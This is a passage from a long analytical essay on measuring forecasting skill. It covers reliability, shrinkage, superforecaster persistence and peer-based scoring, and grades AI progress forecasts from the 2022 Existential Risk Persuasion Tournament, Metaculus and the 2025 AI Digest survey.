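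That is much better than the table suggests for a record of this length. One reason is that an open tournament attracts people of very different ability and diligence, which makes t large. Reliability would be lower in a group of already selected experts. If t were a third as large and nothing else changed, reliability on the same 43 questions would be only 0.39. The other reason is that random halves contain questions about the same events, so luck on linked questions can raise both scores and inflate the measured reliability.

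### When people answer different questions

Contestants in most tournaments choose their questions, so their average scores aren't directly comparable. A hierarchical model accounts for this by treating each score as the sum of the forecaster's skill, the question's easiness, an effect for how early the forecast was made, and noise. It estimates these parts together and pulls each person's estimated skill toward the average, more strongly when there is less evidence about that person.

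Suppose Ana answers 20 easy questions and gets a Brier score of 0.08, while Ben answers 100 hard ones and gets 0.20. Ana's score is better only because her questions were easier. A typical contestant would have scored 0.09 on Ana's questions and 0.22 on Ben's, so Ana's lead over that contestant is 0.01 and Ben's is 0.02. With the same t and s as in the table, shrinkage reduces Ana's lead to 0.002 and Ben's to 0.01.

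The model has to estimate skill and easiness together, because a question answered mostly by strong forecasters would otherwise look easy. It also needs overlap in who answered which questions. If one group answered only questions about elections and another only questions about exchange rates, the model can't separate a difference in skill between the groups from a difference in how easy their questions were.

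Item response models, which come from educational testing, add a number λ for how strongly each question separates good forecasters from bad ones. In the simplest version,

score = easiness + λ × skill + noise.

If the noise is the same on every question, the information a question provides is proportional to λ². One question with a λ of 2 provides as much information as four with a λ of 1, and a question about a coin toss provides none because skill makes no difference.

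SAGE, a research team that competed in IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition in 2018 and 2019, compared these methods by using past scores, activity and test results to predict how accurate people would be on later questions. After 80 questions in the first season, these predictors explained 34% of the lasting differences between forecasters when SAGE averaged past scores adjusted for question difficulty, 41% when it used a hierarchical model and 57% when it used an item response model. After 200 questions in the second season, the figures were 41%, 48% and 53%, respectively.

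In a stricter test, where SAGE fitted its predictions on one set of questions and checked them on another, the item response model lost its advantage over the simpler hierarchical model. The two did about equally well, and both beat the simple average. The hierarchical model ran in seconds, while the item response model could take an hour or more.

Item response estimates can also be reliable but predict accuracy poorly. In the Good Judgment Project data, their reliability was 0.89, higher than that of ordinary Brier scores, but their correlation with people's Brier scores on the other half of the questions was only 0.22. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest using simpler scores when most people answer only a small share of the questions. Agreement between two halves of a record shows that some trait of the forecaster is stable, but that trait may not be accuracy. People's ratings of their own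 expertise, for example, had a reliability of 0.97 but no correlation with accuracy.

### What shrinkage can and cannot undo

Shrinkage can correct for picking a forecaster's best category if the model includes every category. Suppose the difference between people's true skill in a category and their overall skill has a standard deviation of 0.005, and a forecaster scored 0.03 better on 20 election questions than on the rest. The reliability of that 0.03 difference is 0.000025/(0.000025 + 0.0005), or about 5%, so the model's estimate of the forecaster's extra skill on elections is only about 0.001.

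How strongly to shrink a forecaster's score in one category depends on how specialised skill is. In research on expert predictions that the political scientist Philip Tetlock published in 2005, experts' results inside and outside their specialities were moderately related. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the correlation was 0.39 for calibration, which measures whether, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. It was 0.31 for discrimination, which measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Noise lowers both figures, so they don't prove that skill is narrow, but they give little support for assuming that a good record in one subject carries over fully to another.

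Shrinkage can't correct for forecasts left out because they scored badly. If a forecaster with no edge answers 100 questions and shows only the best 50, the average relative score on those 50 will be about 0.079. With the 50 treated as a fair sample, the formula gives a reliability of one third and an estimated true lead of 0.026, although the true lead is zero.

A longer record makes this worse. If the same forecaster shows only the best 500 of 1,000 questions, the reliability rises to 0.83 and the estimated lead to 0.066. Scoring the hidden questions as zero helps only partly, because their scores averaged −0.079 in the first case. There, it halves the measured lead to 0.04, which shrinkage reduces to 0.02.

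### Superforecasters from year to year

Every estimate of lasting skill assumes that skill persists to some degree. The best-known evidence on this comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran for four seasons and scored many of the same people in several of them. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.37 between forecasters' ranks in the second and third seasons, and 0.44 between the third and fourth. In the project's prediction markets, where people traded instead of stating probabilities, the correlations between earnings ranks were only 0.25 and 0.18.

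These figures are far above zero, so the rankings weren't just luck. They are also well below the 0.74 for random halves, even though a season had over 100 questions. Part of the gap may be a real change in skill or effort. If each season's ranking had a reliability of 0.8, a correlation of 0.44 would imply a correlation of 0.55 between true skill in one season and the next. Shared luck within a season could explain some of the rest. The lower, season-to-season correlations are more relevant for predicting how a forecaster will do next year.

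Tetlock, who helped lead the project, makes a stronger claim about its best forecasters. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, he and Dan Gardner report that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next. As a group, superforecasters increased their lead over other forecasters in the second and third years, when regression to the mean should have reduced it.

The book gives a year-to-year correlation of about 0.65 for individual forecasters, which is higher than the rank correlations above but still too low to explain this result. If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2% average 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should average 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean the following year, and only about 26% of them should still be in the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.44, about 14% should. For 70% to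 stay there, the correlation would have to be about 0.95, or something would have to have improved the superforecasters' scores by about 0.9 standard deviations between the two years.

Teamwork could have caused such an improvement, because the project put its new superforecasters into teams with one another. Tetlock and Gardner report that people became about 50% more accurate after joining one of these teams. In the first year, ordinary teams had been 23% more accurate than people working alone.

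Training may have helped too. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people who completed an optional training course were 0.42 standard deviations more accurate than those who didn't. The researchers concluded, partly from experiments, that the training caused most of this difference, and that better forecasters choosing to take the course explained less of it. Being called a superforecaster may also have made people work harder.

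In Aldous's simulations, luck often lifts middling forecasters above the most accurate ones, which is a reason to doubt the original selection. A second season is the right way to check, but the superforecasters' circumstances changed between the two seasons, so their growing lead doesn't show how accurately the first season measured their skill. Some of them could have been lucky at first and then improved on a strong team. Leaving a random half of each year's top 2% to work alone would have been a cleaner test.

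The evidence supports a narrower claim than the book makes, which is that good forecasters tend to stay good and that a selected group working together can stay at the top for years. We don't know how many of the original 2% would have stayed there without help, but the correlations suggest a minority.

### Two later tests

Atanasov and Himmelstein report a test of persistence over a shorter period in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. Forecasters' accuracy on the first half of the questions to resolve correlated with their accuracy on the second half at 0.36 for 326 volunteers in the first season and 0.54 for 547 paid workers in the second season. The volunteers had answered an average of 14 questions each and the paid workers 55, which probably explains much of the difference.

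On Metaculus, past success has been a less useful guide. An employee of the site looked at 1,033 yes-or-no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, he ranked forecasters by their reputation score before the question opened, took the median forecast of the top 5 to 30, and compared it with the median of everyone else. The top five did worse than the rest. Groups of 20 or more did better, but only on questions with fewer than about 200 forecasters. On more popular questions, the rest did better on average, whatever the size of the top group.

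This doesn't mean the top forecasters had merely been lucky. They did much better than randomly chosen groups of the same size, which is the fairer test of individual skill because the comparison with everyone else also measures the benefit of averaging. If five good forecasters are each off by 10 percentage points in unrelated directions, their average is typically off by 4.5 points. If 200 weaker forecasters are each off by 20 points, their average is typically off by only 1.4. Real forecasters share many errors, so averaging a large crowd helps less than this, but the benefit can still easily outweigh a moderate difference in skill.

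The Metaculus test has other weaknesses. The reputation score rewarded participation as well as accuracy, and a small group's forecasts go out of date sooner than those of a crowd where someone is always updating. Metaculus's own combined forecast, which includes everyone but gives more weight to people with good records, usually beat all the alternatives. It also pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so the weights may not explain all of its advantage.

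### Signs of skill before the questions resolve

When few questions have resolved, other information about a forecaster can help estimate their skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many such indicators on the same 515 people. The table shows how strongly each indicator was related to accuracy on questions not used to calculate it.

| Indicator | Correlation with accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
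| Past Brier scores | 0.74 | Needs resolved questions |
| Forecasts close to the crowd's | 0.60 | Penalises people who are right when the crowd is wrong |
| Small changes when updating | 0.45 | Partly repeats closeness to the crowd |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 | Measures effort as well as judgment |
| Reasoning and numeracy tests | 0.27 | Says little once scores are available |
| Confident first forecasts | 0.15 | Overconfident people give them too |
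| Political knowledge | 0.10 | Weak |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | No relation to accuracy |

These correlations come from random halves of the questions and would probably be lower from one season to the next. Using separate questions still matters. When Atanasov and Himmelstein calculated the indicator and accuracy from the same questions, the correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.69 for closeness to the crowd and from 0.45 to 0.51 for small updates.

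Frequent updating is partly a work habit, since someone who checks the news replaces an old forecast before it further worsens a score averaged over days. SAGE similarly found that, until about 40 questions had resolved, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted their later accuracy better than their past scores did. Forecast counts were much less useful for predicting the accuracy of paid workers, who all had to make a minimum number of forecasts each week. If an organiser announced that frequent updates counted as a sign of skill, forecasters would also make many pointless ones.

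Answering more questions is an even less dependable sign of skill. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, it correlated with slightly worse accuracy (r = 0.25), but an earlier analysis of the project by Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues found that better forecasters answered more questions.

Forecasters' written explanations also provide some information about their skill. In two sets of tournament data that Atanasov and Himmelstein review, people who compared an event with similar past cases were more accurate, with correlations of 0.18 and 0.32. Those who wrote more about the future were less accurate.

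### What a cognitive test adds

Newer research reports far stronger results for cognitive tests. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, gave 170 people a set of tests and asked them to forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. Test results correlated with forecasting accuracy at 0.71, and at 0.67 in a second study with 1,194 people and 36 questions.

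The difference from 0.27 probably comes more from the people and the task than from the tests. Everyone in the newer studies answered the same questions in a few online sessions, estimating a range for a number's value on a later date. That task is more like a numeracy test than following a foreign election for three months is. Volunteers in a geopolitical tournament may also be more alike in ability, and a test can't explain differences in accuracy if everyone does well on it.

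Merkle and colleagues also found that most of the tests distinguish better among people of low ability than among people of high ability, so they are better for excluding weak forecasters than for finding the best ones. A short selection of tests can be enough to exclude weak forecasters. A selection that took about 17 minutes had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy, compared with 0.70 for the full set, which took 103 minutes. One of the most informative tests measured denominator neglect, the tendency to notice how many winning tickets a lottery has and overlook the total number of tickets.

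The reliability formula gives a way to compare a test with a track record. The correlation between an average score and true skill is √R, so a test that has a correlation of ρ with skill is worth

n = (s²/t²) × ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

resolved questions. With s ten times t, a correlation of 0.3 is worth about 10 questions and one of 0.6 about 56. With the ratio implied by the Good Judgment Project's random halves, they are worth about one question and four. A test is therefore most valuable in a group where scores are noisy and skills similar, but that is also where the tests have the most difficulty telling people apart. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, past performance predicted later accuracy better than test results did once 20 questions had resolved.

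### Agreement with other forecasters

Closeness to the crowd is the strongest early indicator in the table, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose an event has true probability p, a forecaster says q, and the crowd says c = p + e, where the crowd's error e averages zero and has nothing to do with the forecaster's. The expected squared distance between them is

(q − p)² + E[e²].

The second term is the same for everyone, so the people closest to the crowd are, on average, also closest to the truth. The usual Brier score has the same form, with the outcome in place of the crowd's forecast. But the outcome is always 0 or 1, so when the true probability is 50%, the outcome is 50 points away from it, while a good crowd's forecast might be 10 points away.

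Distinguishing a forecaster who knows the true probabilities from one who is 10 percentage points off takes about 400 questions with even odds if they are scored against outcomes, but only 16 if they are scored against a crowd that is itself typically 10 points off. Those 16 questions don't have to resolve.

The calculation fails if the crowd and the forecaster make the same mistakes. If the true probability is 80% and everyone else says 50%, a forecaster who also says 50% gets a perfect score, and one who says 80% gets a penalty of 0.09. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that, in a study of 175 people and 11 questions, closeness to the crowd was somewhat better at identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones. People who can see the crowd's forecast can also copy it. Atanasov and Himmelstein expect the method to be especially useful for questions about existential risk, which may take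 decades to resolve, but nobody has checked whether the crowd's errors average out on those questions.

### Scoring people against the best of their peers

In *WOMAC*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise that uses outcomes to decide which peers to trust. To score a forecaster on one question, their general method finds the combination of other forecasters that best predicted the outcomes of the other questions. It then measures how far the forecaster's prediction on the scored question is from that combination's prediction. In practice, they use a simple average of the most accurate few percent of the other forecasters.

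In their example, an event with a true probability of 5% happens. A forecaster who sensibly said 6% would get a Brier score of 0.88, close to the worst possible. If the best peers averaged 4%, the new score would be 0.0004. A forecaster judged this way has much less reason to hide a forecast that turned out badly by chance, because dropping it would barely improve their average. Forecasters could still improve their averages by hiding forecasts, but they would have to hide the ones that disagreed with the best peers.

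Srinivasan and colleagues tested the method on a 2023 contest by the blog Astral Codex Ten, with 1,683 people who had each answered all 50 questions, and on part of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, with 304 people and 58 questions. They repeatedly drew between 5 and 40 questions, calculated everyone's new and ordinary scores, and checked which better predicted people's ordinary Brier scores on ten other questions. In both contests, the new scores correlated clearly better with those Brier scores than ordinary scores based on the same number of questions did. Averaging about the top 5% of peers worked best, though the exact share made little difference.

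The test used random draws from a single contest, so it has the same weakness as random halves. The most accurate 5% could be people who made the same lucky bet on a group of linked questions. Srinivasan and colleagues assume that questions are independent and suggest fitting the method separately to each group of linked questions, which leaves less data for choosing peers in each group.

They also hope the method will lead contestants to forecast more honestly. They prove that, under certain assumptions, honest forecasting is an equilibrium in a winner-take-all contest that scores people against the true probabilities, but their proof doesn't cover a contest that scores people against an estimate built from their rivals' forecasts. They argue that forecasters will have little reason to guess their rivals' forecasts, because outcomes determine which rivals count. That is plausible when many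 questions have resolved. When only five or ten have, luck largely determines which rivals count, and a forecaster with unusual but correct views could get a worse score than under the ordinary rule.

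## Who has forecast AI well, judging by the questions that have resolved?

No group of forecasters has yet shown a lasting advantage at predicting AI. Domain experts did better than superforecasters on several well-known AI questions from 2022, but the two groups did equally well across all the resolved questions in the same tournament. Whether the experts look better depends on which questions one counts, and people began choosing those questions after they knew the answers.

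### A tournament about catastrophes

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and asked them 172 questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how people first forecast alone and then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone could revise their forecasts again.

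The institute promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, it also wanted to reward written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* says the discussion should have brought the two groups together but didn't.

The discussion still matters for scoring because experts and superforecasters had read each other's arguments, so they probably shared more errors than two groups working separately would have. Both groups also stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

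### Level over 38 questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports differences in accuracy in standard deviations, which measure a gap relative to the usual spread between forecasters. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th.

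A sample of educated members of the public did much worse. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. So the tournament could detect a large difference in accuracy, and there was none between experts and superforecasters.

However, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat simple algorithms that predicted no change or extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change would have worked terribly for AI benchmarks in those years, so that algorithm must have made up for those errors on questions where little changed.

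Combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right group. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, equivalent to moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. That is more than five times the largest gap between groups. Even so, there was only weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, and none that they beat the trend. Most participants made the same mistake about AI, which taking the median couldn't correct.

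### Four surprises about AI

AI systems did better than either group expected on four tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), QuALITY (questions about long texts), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to each actual result, and the ratio between the two groups' probabilities.

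| Test | Experts | Superforecasters | Odds in favour of the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 to 1 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 to 1 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 to 1 |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 to 1 |

If the four results were independent, multiplying their odds would give about 65 to 1. Someone who started out undecided about which group's forecasts to believe would then be 98% sure it was the experts'.

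But the results weren't independent, because faster progress in language models raised all four scores. If they count as a single surprise about the pace of AI, the fair odds are roughly those for one typical question, about 3 to 1, which would leave the same undecided person only about 75% sure.

The probability of all four results implied by each group's forecasts gives the same range. If the results were independent, it would be 0.2% for the experts and 0.003% for the superforecasters, which again gives 65 to 1. If an Olympiad gold would always have come with the other three results, the probability of all four is just the probability of the gold, which was 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, or 3.7 to 1. The true ratio is somewhere between these two. Treating the three language benchmarks as one surprise and the Olympiad as another gives about 10 to 1.

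The Olympiad result also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that systems from Google and OpenAI solved the same five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Those five were no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. If one of the five had been as hard as the sixth, neither system would have won gold. The combined odds, multiplied as before, would have been 16 to 1 instead of 65 to 1, even though the systems would have been just as capable.

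Another reason to discount these odds is that they probably don't penalise excessive optimism. The percentages for the three benchmarks most naturally mean the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI reached. On that reading, someone certain in 2022 that every benchmark would reach 100% would beat both groups, even if the real scores ended well short of that. A proper scoring rule applied to the whole forecast would penalise the overshoot.

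The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters, but they also gave the four outcomes low probabilities, averaging 24.6% compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the experts' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82. Forecasting 50% each time would have scored better, at 0.25.

### Is it fair to count only the AI questions?

There is a strong case for scoring the AI questions separately. AI was one of the tournament's subjects from the start, and the organisers recruited AI experts to forecast it, so nobody invented the category after seeing the results. Someone deciding whom to believe about AI has little reason to care who better predicted the price of hydrogen. Climate specialists made the expert forecasts of that price, so their mistakes are little evidence about the AI specialists' judgment.

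Counting all 38 questions isn't neutral either. Many of them were about things that stayed the same, which favours cautious forecasters, just as a run of breakthroughs favours bold ones. The mix depended on which subjects the organisers chose.

The four tests weren't the only AI questions among the 38, and a fair comparison would also count the other indicators of AI progress. The four became famous because their results were surprising. The headline of *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (September 2025) continues "They were all wrong", and a reader who saw only that would not learn that the groups had tied overall. If AI had stalled while green technology boomed, journalists would probably have written about the climate questions.

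Choosing the climate questions could make the superforecasters look better. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50, and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. This pattern may mean only that people tend to be optimistic about their own field.

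The overall tie implies that the experts did much worse than the superforecasters on the 34 questions other than the four AI tests, taken together. For a rough estimate, suppose all 38 were yes-or-no questions with Brier scores. The experts' advantage on the four AI tests would add up to 0.94, so to tie, the superforecasters would have to score better by an average of about 0.028 on the other 34. That is nearly the expected gap between someone who is typically off by 10 percentage points and someone who is off by 20. The institute scored the questions differently, so the real figure may differ.

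On balance, it's fair to judge AI forecasters on AI questions, as long as we count all the questions and don't treat linked results as independent. Judged that way, the four tests are modest evidence that the experts had a better idea of how fast AI would improve. They aren't good evidence that the experts are better forecasters in general, or even that they will forecast AI better in the next few years.

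### Why a run of surprises favours the bulls

Someone in 2022 who knew nothing about AI but always expected new technology to succeed would have given perhaps 60% to each of the four results. If we multiply the odds as before, this person would beat the experts by 65 to 1, the same margin by which the experts beat the superforecasters.

When every surprise is that AI progressed faster than expected, the ranking mostly reflects how optimistic forecasters were. A forecaster who had good reasons to expect fast progress gets the same credit as one who expects it every year. More questions of the same kind don't help, since both would do well on them. Only questions where AI falls short of expectations can separate the two, because the well-informed forecaster should have predicted some of those shortfalls.

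Reports of underestimated progress can also overlap, so each new one is not necessarily fresh evidence for the bulls. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, had forecasters predict AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that the results on MATH fell far outside what they had thought likely. MATH was also one of the four tests in the 2022 tournament. The two studies used different questions and deadlines, but they largely recorded the same jump in ability.

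Some bullish forecasts about AI have failed. *2025 in AI predictions* grades public predictions that came due that year, including one that AI would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. The best score it lists is 37.2%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro. People rarely repost failed predictions like this one, so bullish forecasters as a group look more accurate than they are.

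The direction of the surprises has also changed over time. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Someone who always expected fast progress would have looked like a slightly poor forecaster then and an excellent one four years later, with the same views.

### The dispute over Metaculus's record

The most heated argument about an AI forecasting record took place in 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest, because it concerned forecasts made largely before ChatGPT. In an analysis that March, the Metaculus community had an average Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions. Critics called this "near chance", since forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25.

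Metaculus replied that the analysis had used only a small subset of its AI questions. On all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions it had filed under AI, the community scored 0.207 and Metaculus's own combined forecast scored 0.182.

Whether 0.207 is near chance depends partly on how predictable the events were. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities would still score worse than 0.207, on average, on questions with probabilities between about 30% and 70%. Metaculus also simulated how a perfectly calibrated community would score, treating the community's forecasts as the events' true probabilities. The simulated community scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

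A more direct check is to suppose that the community's forecasts had nothing to do with the outcomes, and that each outcome was a coin flip. If the forecasts are typically a distance d from 50%, the average Brier score over 64 questions should be 0.25 + d², with a standard deviation of d/8. The observed 0.207 is then better than expected by

(0.043 + d²)/(d/8)

standard deviations. This is smallest when d is about 0.21, where it equals 3.3. So however bold the community was, luck would produce such a good score less than once in 2,000 tries if the questions were independent. The same calculation for a score of 0.237 on 30 questions, for example, gives at least 1.2 standard deviations, which luck could easily produce. A small subset could therefore look like chance even though the full set did not.

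That doesn't settle the dispute entirely in Metaculus's favour. If the 64 questions were so closely linked that they were worth only 16 independent ones, the chance of scoring 0.207 by luck could be as high as 5%. Metaculus also averaged each score over the whole time a question was open, so the community got credit for days when the news had almost settled the answer. And Metaculus was defending its own product, as a reader pointed out in the comments while asking for the data.

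For the 88 questions that asked for a number or a date, Metaculus used the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of all the yes-or-no forecasts implied by a prediction, such as the chance that the value will be below 10 or below 11. The community scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. Metaculus's combined forecast was slightly worse than the community's here, at 0.103, so which of the two looks better depends on which questions one counts. The combined forecast pushes predictions toward the extremes, and a co-author of the reply said in the comments that the community had already been overconfident on the worst-scoring questions.

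### What a later count found

A few months later, Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored a set of 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019, of which 69 had resolved. About 70% of the combined forecasts did better than treating every value as equally likely, which gets a log score of zero. But the average log score was only 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site, where higher is better. The questions may have been harder, or people may have put less effort into them.

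Prieto checked where each outcome fell within the range that Metaculus had predicted and found no overall bias. But within categories, Metaculus had underestimated progress on benchmarks, overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and slightly overestimated economic indicators.

Metaculus forecasters would have seemed too cautious about AI if judged only on benchmarks, and too excited if judged only on papers and computing. Prieto avoided this selection by reporting every category. The differences between benchmarks and the other three categories had p-values below 0.01, low enough to survive a correction for three comparisons, though they would be weaker evidence if the questions were linked.

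The overestimates are harder to interpret. Prieto notes that some questions about computing power concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and that the number of papers in a given half-year may depend on conference deadlines. A forecaster could have been wrong about both and still have understood AI progress well.

### The forecasts for 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a public survey asking people to predict AI progress by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for 421 respondents. Most were early in their careers, and half expected AI to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. They expected much faster progress than the public did, so the survey tests whether people with such expectations made accurate predictions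 for 2025.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
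| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast and two were below it. If the medians had been unbiased and the questions independent, there would have been a 23% chance of at least five outcomes landing above the median. The survey therefore doesn't show that these forecasters were generally too cautious.

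On the five benchmarks, expecting faster progress no longer helped. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 had tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but they were slightly less accurate than people who expected them later. Their average accuracy scores were −0.014 and +0.059 respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). The typical forecaster already expected rapid progress, unlike in the 2022 tournament, so there was less to gain from expecting even more.

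Some of the medians in the table deserve less credit than they appear to. The median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but people had answered at different times. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median among people who answered before this was about 30% below the final score, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% above it, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Comparing one person's January forecast with another's November forecast would mostly show which of them had heard about o3.

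The outcomes can be uncertain too. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from about 6 points to about 13. The RE-Bench result came from one model on five of the seven tasks, and a newer model might have done better.

Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave a starting figure from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many people expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the right starting point they would have predicted at most about $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. In Prieto's data, forecasters had slightly overestimated economic indicators, so the idea that AI improves quickly on benchmarks but disappoints in the economy doesn't fit both records.

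People could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the seven questions, 77% of these ranges contained it, close to the intended 80%, but for the revenue question only 58% did. Although there were hundreds of ranges, they concern only seven outcomes, so the sample is small.

Finally, the survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. The average Brier score is 0.26, no better than forecasting 50% each time. OpenAI dropped its fourth category, persuasion, in April 2025, so nobody could score that question. This omission is harmless because the forecasters didn't choose it.

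### The expert panel of 2026

The most ambitious attempt to build a lasting record is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. Its members are AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The same people answer questions that the institute fixes in advance, so researchers should eventually be able to compare them without anyone choosing the questions afterwards. Most of the questions haven't resolved yet, so it's too early to tell much about who is best.

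Its fourth survey covered AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of very large data centres. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute designed the questions to get forecasts about whether AI will speed up its own development so much that its capabilities explode, as some experts believe. If a panel forecasts benchmark scores, the first results will tend to make it look too cautious, even if its forecasts are good.

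A record score on a benchmark can rise but not fall. A forecast of 60% by the end of 2027 can therefore turn out to be too low at any time, but nobody can know that it was too high until the deadline. Suppose a panel makes ten unbiased forecasts, and five of the final scores will be above the forecasts and five below. Halfway to the deadline, AI might already have passed two of the ten, so a count at that point would show two underestimates and no overestimates.

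The panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, asked superforecasters when AI would beat their score on ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* criticizes the Forecasting Research Institute's blog post about the survey for leaving out nuance in the full report. Five months later, the institute judged that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters' score.

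The institute has claimed only a tie, however, and the date of a win may depend on the measure. In the spring, Good Judgment put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039 and the best AI's at 0.059, while some AI systems already ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. Anyone scoring the panel has to use the measure the question specified.

The panelists have meanwhile become more bullish. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53% between the first survey and the eighth. That answer also replaced "technology of the decade" as the most common one among superforecasters. If people now expect rapid progress, another year of it will do less to distinguish bullish forecasters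 from the rest.

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. About 13 independent questions like this would all have to resolve no to cancel out the advantage of roughly 3 to 1 that the experts gained from the four AI tests.

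## How should an individual AI forecaster's record be judged?

Many of the people best known for predicting AI made their predictions outside any tournament, in essays, debates, interviews and social media posts. Most of these predictions came without probabilities, and nobody agreed in advance how to score them. To judge these people's accuracy, someone has to decide which statements were predictions, turn them into claims that can be true or false, and grade them, and at each step admirers and critics can make choices that favor their own view of the forecaster.

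### How an informal record takes shape

Selection begins before anyone scores a forecaster's record, because people remember the predictions that came true. In 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 looks like", an essay imagining the next five years of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said "He got it all right" before listing several exceptions. If the essay had been badly wrong, few people would still be discussing it.

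Many people have made predictions about AI that are now forgotten. Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted one another. When guesses vary that much, somebody is likely to be close by luck, and a reader who hears only about that person will overestimate their skill.

Turning prose into claims is also a matter of judgment, so two readers of the same essay can disagree about how many predictions it contains and therefore about what share came true. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) counted even "The hype is building" in Kokotajlo's essay as a prediction for 2022. The grader listed 33 predictions, then gave the same job to an AI model, which listed 29. The grader accepted 23 of these, including two the grader had missed.

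### Kurzweil's 86%

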